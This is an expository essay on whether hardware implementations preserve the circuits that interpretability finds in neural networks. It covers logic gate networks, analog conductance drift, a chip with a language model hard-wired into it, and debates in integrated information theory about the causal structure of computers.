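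The trained network is a fixed list of logic gates and the connections between them, with no weights. It picks the digit whose group of output gates produces the most 1s. With 384,000 gates, it classified 98.47% of the MNIST test images correctly, about the same as an ordinary network with 22.6 million weights. Logic gate networks do less well on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the largest one had 5.12 million gates and reached 62.14%, while the best fully connected networks, which were given the photographs in more colours, reached 74.3%. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) describes versions with memory, which also become fully Boolean after training.

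Petersen and colleagues ran their networks on ordinary processors, packing one bit from each of 64 images into a 64-bit number so that one instruction could apply a gate to all of them. But the list of gates and connections is already a netlist, so a manufacturer could turn each learned gate into a physical one. The network level and the hardware level would then have the same parts.

### A complete netlist is still hard to read

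Petersen and colleagues counted the gates of each type in a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 12,000 gates per layer. The first layer had many AND, OR, NAND and NOR gates. The second and third had more gates that pass on one input or invert it, which in effect shortens the network for some signals. In the last layer, XOR and its inverse were the most common. These counts describe the network's structure, but not how it recognises images.

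In principle, we can write down exactly how the network classifies an image. Each gate has two inputs, so after four layers an output gate depends on at most 2⁴ = 16 bits of the image. Each of the ten kinds of object has 1,200 output gates, so the score for "frog" is the number of true formulas in a list of 1,200, each involving at most 16 bits. This account is complete and correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on every gate. But it would run to hundreds of pages, and most readers would still not understand how the network recognizes frogs. A network of this size also classifies only about half of the photographs correctly.

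Much of that length might be redundant, and if so a computer could shorten it. *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* (2025) tested this with a solver that looks for logically equivalent gates, which can be merged. When training had chosen only the connections from the input to the first layer, the solver found almost nothing to remove. A cruder method, which merges gates that only behave similarly, could halve a small network of 9,000 gates. The result was as accurate as a network trained at the smaller size, but it still had about 4,500 gates to explain.

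Some researchers instead train the network to be readable. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024) trains the connections as well as the gates, with the aim of extracting rules that people can follow in areas such as medical diagnosis. This approach seems most promising for tasks that a short rule can describe.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) describes a training procedure that produces a logical formula first and then compiles it into a neural network, so there is a record of which neurons carry out each AND, OR or XOR. The network is guaranteed to match the formula only on inputs of exactly 0 and 1, and the paper assigns no logical meaning to the network's behaviour between those values. The guarantee doesn't imply that the formula is right about cases missing from the training data.

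In all these networks, the hardware part of the problem has more or less disappeared. The remaining task is to describe thousands of gates more briefly than by listing them. Rival descriptions can still fit, as with the XOR network, which had 45,543 explanations even though it was completely known.

### Weights stored as conductances

Analog in-memory computing also gives each weight its own physical location, but it computes with physical behavior that digital designers try to suppress. Each weight is the *conductance* of a memory cell, which is the current the cell passes per volt. One common type of cell uses a material that conducts well when it is crystalline and badly when it is glassy, and a pulse of heat can set it anywhere in between.

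The cells lie in a grid. The chip applies a voltage Vᵢ to each row i, representing an activation. By Ohm's law, the cell where row i meets column j passes a current of Gᵢⱼ × Vᵢ, where Gᵢⱼ is its conductance. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the total at the end of column j is

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij}V_i$$

which is one output of a matrix multiplication. For example, if two rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts and the cells in a column have conductances of 10 and 5 microsiemens, each cell contributes 1 microamp and the column carries 2. No multiplier or adder takes part. A conductance can't be negative, so the chip usually stores each weight as the difference between two cells. Converters at the edges of the grid translate between voltages or currents and ordinary digital numbers.

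However, the conductances never exactly match the trained weights. Setting a cell is imprecise, and reading it adds random noise. The wires also have some resistance, so if many cells in the same row draw current, less voltage reaches the far end. Each weight's contribution then depends on how much current the other cells draw, which the equation above doesn't account for.

In cells that use the glassy material, the conductance also falls with time, roughly as

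$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

where t is the time since programming, t₀ is the time of the first measurement and ν is a small number that differs somewhat from cell to cell. If ν were the same everywhere, all the outputs would shrink by the same factor and the chip could simply scale them back up. The differences between cells cause more trouble.

The pair-matching network shows why. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), its last layer computes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and any positive result means "no match". Suppose we build this layer in such a grid and compare the layer at one minute and at 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) after programming.

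| Time and drift | 1 becomes | 0.99 becomes | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 minute | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no match |
| After 1,000 minutes, ν = 0.05 for both | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.007 | no match |
| After 1,000 minutes, ν = 0.05 and 0.04 | 0.708 | 0.751 | 0 | match |

In the last row, the answer is wrong even though the program and the input are the same. With a weight of 0.5 in place of 0.99, the output would have been 0.33, and the answer would still have been right by a comfortable margin. Engineers therefore often add random errors to the weights during training, which favours networks with wider margins. Thompson similarly proposed testing each evolved design on about ten chips at different temperatures and keeping the ones that work on all of them.

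A drifting conductance, unlike a slightly disturbed bit, doesn't return to its proper value. A researcher who has found a circuit in the trained weights can't assume that the chip implements it, because the chip's weights differ from the trained ones and keep changing. The researcher can measure the conductances and analyse the network on the chip. Another option is to repeat the patching experiments with many random errors of realistic size added to the trained weights, and check that the circuit still works.

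### A language model fixed in silicon

The HC1 chip from Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, has a language model built into it. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* describes the chip as a hard-wired version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The chip can't run any other model, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B* (2026) reports that AMD bought the company for about $2.9 billion and plans to use the technology in its own accelerators.

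Most of what is public about the design comes from an interview in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). The chip stores the weights in mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed during manufacturing. Taalas changes two of the chip's metal layers to build in a different model. Bajic, who co-founded the company, said that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and does its multiplication, and that the method is "fully digital". Rewritable memory on the same chip holds the keys and values of earlier tokens.

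The main attraction is speed. A GPU with a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second needs 8 milliseconds to read eight billion 16-bit weights, so it can't produce more than 125 tokens per second for a single user. On HC1 the weights never move, and Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second. The chip is also fast without processing many users' requests together. If it handles them one at a time, other people's requests can't change the rounding in a user's computation.

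The link between hardware faults and the network's weights also becomes simpler. A broken multiplier on a GPU affects many weights, but if Bajic's description is right, a fault in one of HC1's weight transistors should affect just one, like changing a single number in the model's file.

HC1 implements a rounded version of the 16-bit Llama. Bajic writes that the chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights (the interview's figure of four bits doesn't match this) and that the model's quality is somewhat lower than on a GPU as a result. A 3-bit weight can take only eight values. A circuit that researchers found in the 16-bit Llama may well still work after such coarse rounding, but they would have to test it again on the rounded weights, as with the pair-matching network in E4M3.

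Fixed weights don't rule out interventions. HC1 supports *low-rank adapters*, small matrices that a user can train and whose product the chip adds to the effect of a built-in matrix. Suppose a researcher wants to stop a weight matrix W from writing a feature with the unit-length direction φ into the residual stream. The required matrix is

$$W' = W - \varphi\,(\varphi^{\mathsf T}W)$$

The second term is a column times a row, which is the smallest possible adapter. So the researcher could remove the feature without changing the hardware, if the chip accepts an adapter for that matrix.

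Taalas keeps the details of HC1's layout secret, so outsiders can't say which transistor holds which weight. If it published them, we could locate the part of the chip that holds a particular attention head's query matrix, which has no fixed place on a GPU. But we still couldn't locate a feature such as "the preceding token was Marta", because neither HC1 nor a GPU needs to compute the feature's strength to run the model.

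The map would also not show what the attention head does. Someone who photographed HC1 layer by layer, as the Visual6502 group did with the 6502, could at best recover eight billion coarsely rounded weights. Meta released more precise versions of those weights in 2024, each with a known place in a file, and researchers still have to run patching experiments to learn how the model uses them.

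## Whether a chip shares the causal structure of the network it runs

A chip can produce all the same outputs as the network it runs and still have very different wiring. Under causal abstraction, this difference doesn't matter as long as corresponding interventions have matching effects. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues, leads to a stricter comparison in which the wiring matters. Its supporters conclude that a computer doesn't reproduce the causal structure of what it simulates. If they are right, a circuit found in a language model may not describe anything in the machine.

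### What integrated information measures

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) proposes that every experience has five properties, such as being a single whole. It translates each property into a requirement on physical systems, then equates an experience with the causal structure of a system that meets all five. Researchers can calculate that structure without accepting that it is an experience, and only the calculation is relevant to interpretability.

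The calculation treats a system as a set of units, each on or off. It starts from a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, which a researcher can in principle obtain by putting the units into each state and watching what follows. The table shows how strongly the current state constrains the system's own previous and next states. The researcher then measures how much of that constraint disappears when the system is cut in two. The loss under the least damaging cut is the system's integrated information.

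Suppose unit A copies B, and B copies A. Cutting the connection in either direction changes what the pair does, so the pair is integrated. Now suppose A copies B, but B keeps its own value. Cutting the path from A to B changes nothing, because A never affected B, so the pair scores zero. For the same reason, any system in which signals only flow forward scores zero as a whole.

The researcher repeats this for every subset of units, and for coarser units made by grouping small ones. The highest-scoring subset is a *complex*. The researcher then sets it aside and searches again, dividing the system into complexes that don't overlap. A second number, Φ, is the sum of the causal contributions of the parts and combinations inside a complex.

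### Four units and a computer that simulates them

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small system with a computer that simulates it. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the example in more detail.

The small system has four units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 logic gates. Some form registers that hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, and others store a program that specifies which state follows which. A multiplexer, a kind of selector switch, uses the current state to select the next one. Buffers hold the result until the clock signal loads it into the registers. The registers then go through the same sequence of states as the four units, indefinitely.

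| | Four-unit system | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of the small system | 1 | 8 |
| Integrated information of the whole | above zero | zero |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | high for its size | at most 6 in each complex |

The researchers also replaced the small system with one that follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The new system had a substantially different causal structure, but the computer simulating it still consisted of much the same small complexes.

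A computer can fail the test because of its clock. The clock drives the registers, but in an ordinary design nothing in the registers affects the clock, so cutting the path from the registers back to the clock makes no difference. Marshall and colleagues also point to bottlenecks, where the influence of many parts must pass through a few components. Grouping the gates into larger units doesn't help, because each larger unit must itself be integrated, and the groups that qualify don't correspond to P, Q, R and S.

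Marshall and colleagues argue that a bigger computer of this design would break up in the same way, however sophisticated its program. For AI hardware, this conclusion is inferred from the architecture, not measured. A system of four units has 15 subsets to test, while one of 117 has about 1.7 × 10³⁵, and analysing the computer was feasible only because its bottlenecks allow shortcuts. A GPU has billions of transistors. They leave open what the theory implies for chips modelled on the brain and for quantum computers.

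The computer, however, implements the four-unit system by the standard of causal abstraction. If someone flips the bit for P just after an update, the multiplexer selects the state that follows the changed one, and the computer continues as the four units would after the same flip.

Suppose P affects both Q and R, and an engineer wants to remove only its effect on Q. In the small system, the engineer can cut the wire from P to Q. In the computer, both influences pass through the same multiplexer, so the engineer has to rewrite the stored program. Similarly, removing the connection between two neurons in a network running on a GPU means setting a weight to zero, which changes the data but not the wiring.

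The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Causal abstraction, as interpretability researchers use it, concerns what happens when someone sets a variable, whereas integrated information also depends on which physical connections carry the influence.

### Identical behaviour, different scores

The journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three systems that could run a tollbooth, opening the gate after eight coins. They have the same inputs, outputs and cycle of eight overall states, but different causal structures.

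For example, a three-bit counter can use ordinary binary or a Gray code, in which only one bit changes at each step.

| Coins so far | Ordinary binary | Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 110 | 101 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 |

Both counters return to 000 and open the gate on the eighth coin, so drivers couldn't tell the two tollbooths apart. In ordinary binary, the last bit flips with every coin, whatever the other two bits are. Cutting the paths from those bits to the last one therefore changes nothing, and the counter as a whole scores zero. In the Gray code, the next value of every bit depends on at least one other bit, and every one-way cut changes something.

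*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), an earlier statement of the theory, contains a more extreme case. It *unfolds* an integrated system by replacing its feedback loops with chains of extra units that pass old states forward, one unit per time step. The unfolded system gives the same outputs over at least four time steps, but it scores zero because its signals only flow forward.

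Critics base the *unfolding argument* on such cases. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects say and do. Unfolding reduces the score to zero without changing any of that, so the critics argue that no experiment could show that consciousness depends on the score. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) raises a related objection with a thought experiment in which artificial substitutes gradually replace a brain's neurons. If every substitute does its neuron's job, the person keeps reporting the same experiences, and it is hard to believe that those experiences have disappeared.

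Defenders of the theory accept that two systems can behave the same way and have different scores. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, not on the function it performs. In *Consciousness* (2015), Tononi and Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The computer is as real as the brain, but they think only its own physical causal powers count. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the outcome of the dispute will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness.

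That last reply works only if evidence from humans can favour the theory over a rival that predicts the same reports. If the unfolding argument is correct, it can't. Interpretability researchers can leave this unresolved because they can inspect a network's parts and intervene on them, so they don't have to treat two systems with the same outputs as the same.

The four-unit example also differs from a language model because a transformer's signals only flow forward while it computes one token. During that computation, even a physical copy of the transformer, with a separate component for every neuron, would score zero as a whole. (Each generated token does become part of the next input, which creates a loop over longer periods.) So the contrast between an integrated original and a fragmented simulation doesn't carry over directly to language models.

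### Can an attention head cause anything?

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, draw a stronger conclusion from the 117-gate computer. They call the computer an aggregate of "dust" that exists as one thing only for its users. They argue that only integrated systems exist in their own right and that only what exists in this way can properly cause anything, which, taken literally, means that an attention head on a GPU causes nothing.

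However, the paper treats rocks in the same way. When a rock rolls downhill into a parked car, neither is an integrated whole, yet Tononi and colleagues accept that we can still say the rock caused the damage. They also distinguish causes from mere predictors. If one trigger topples two parallel rows of dominoes, a falling domino in one row predicts a fall in the other but doesn't cause it. Holding up a domino would reveal the difference, much as patching does in a network.

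On the opposing view, the two heads that perform induction are real causes at the network level if changing what the first one writes has the predicted effect on the second, however the chip's gates are arranged. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, note that philosophers such as Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini answer Putnam and Searle similarly, by tying computation to causal or mechanistic facts about a system.

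Integrated information theory doesn't always favour the smallest parts either. In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) report that causal power can be stronger at a coarse level than at a fine one. In a digital chip, for example, bits are more predictable than the voltages that represent them. But under the theory, when several levels overlap, only the one with the highest score counts.

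### Defining a machine's own computation

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to define which computation belongs to a physical system itself rather than just to an observer's description of it. They require that physical processes carry the transitions between states and that interventions change those transitions lawfully. The current state, the input and any intervention must also together determine the next state.

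Their test case has two bits, x and y, an input u and the output x. At every step,

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

where ⊕ is XOR. One machine stores x and y in two registers and keeps overwriting them. Another is the unfolded version, with a separate gate for x and y at every step. A lookup table that stores the right output for every input history is the third. All three behave identically over any period that the unfolded version covers.

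Suppose both bits start at 0 and the input is always 1.

| Intervention | Output at steps 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Hold y at 0 from step 1 onwards | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Set y to 0 at step 1 only | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |

In the register machine, holding y at 0 means clamping one register. In the unfolded circuit, it means setting a different gate for every step, and the lookup table may have no part that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that the three have different internal structures. They reply that the unfolding argument misses this difference because it compares only behaviour at the boundary.

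This standard is stricter than causal abstraction with a separate variable for each time step. Under that looser standard, the register machine and the unfolded circuit both implement the same two-bit algorithm. The stricter standard could matter for GPUs, where the software keeps reusing memory cells. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a stored-program computer can meet it. The requirement about the next state would also be hard to meet, because a network's activations don't determine the next ones to the last bit unless the description includes the kernels and the batch. Since exact agreement is unrealistic for physical systems, Kanai and Ma also define an approximate version of the standard.

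Kanai and Ma disagree with integrated information theory about what the units are. They argue that treating a computer's hardware elements as the units is an outsider's choice, since a better unit might be a mixture of several hardware variables. The "Marta" feature is one such mixture. They also allow several levels to count at once, so a fragmented set of gates wouldn't rule out a genuine structure at the network level. But they haven't shown how to find the right units in a real machine, which is the difficult part for interpretability.

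### Dividing Marr's implementation level

Campero and colleagues put the causal structure that integrated information theory describes at Marr's implementation level. Some researchers put attention heads at the same level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scheme of five levels. The upper two, behaviour and computation, roughly match Marr's top and middle levels. The other three replace his single implementation level and cover a system's intrinsic causal structure, the organisation of a whole organism, and the organism together with its environment.

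In this scheme, whether two attention heads carry out induction is a question about computation, and how a GPU's gates affect one another is a question about intrinsic causal structure.

Chandaria and colleagues designed the scheme to compare theories of consciousness. In their illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending largely on which level one thinks matters. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the results are to assumptions and isn't an empirical estimate.

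### Which claims need evidence from the hardware

Supporters and opponents of integrated information theory should expect the same result from a patching experiment. If removing an attention head's output lowers the probability of "Vidal", it does so whether or not the GPU is an integrated whole. Other claims about a deployed model depend on the hardware to different degrees.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
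|---|---|
| This head helps the model perform induction | Patching experiments on the same weights, on any healthy chip |
| The head still does so in the deployed version | The same experiments with the deployed number format and any rounding of the weights |
| The model will choose this token in a near-tie | The chip type, kernels and batch |
| An operator can overwrite this value during a run | Whether the kernel stores the value, and when |
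| A wrong answer came from the network and not from a fault | Repeat runs on other machines |
| The machine is an integrated whole | The netlist, the state of the running chip and a calculation that is currently infeasible |

Only the claim about an integrated whole requires the theory's measure. Someone who uses the theory to argue that a chatbot isn't conscious is making that kind of claim about the chip, and finding another circuit in the network wouldn't confirm or refute it.
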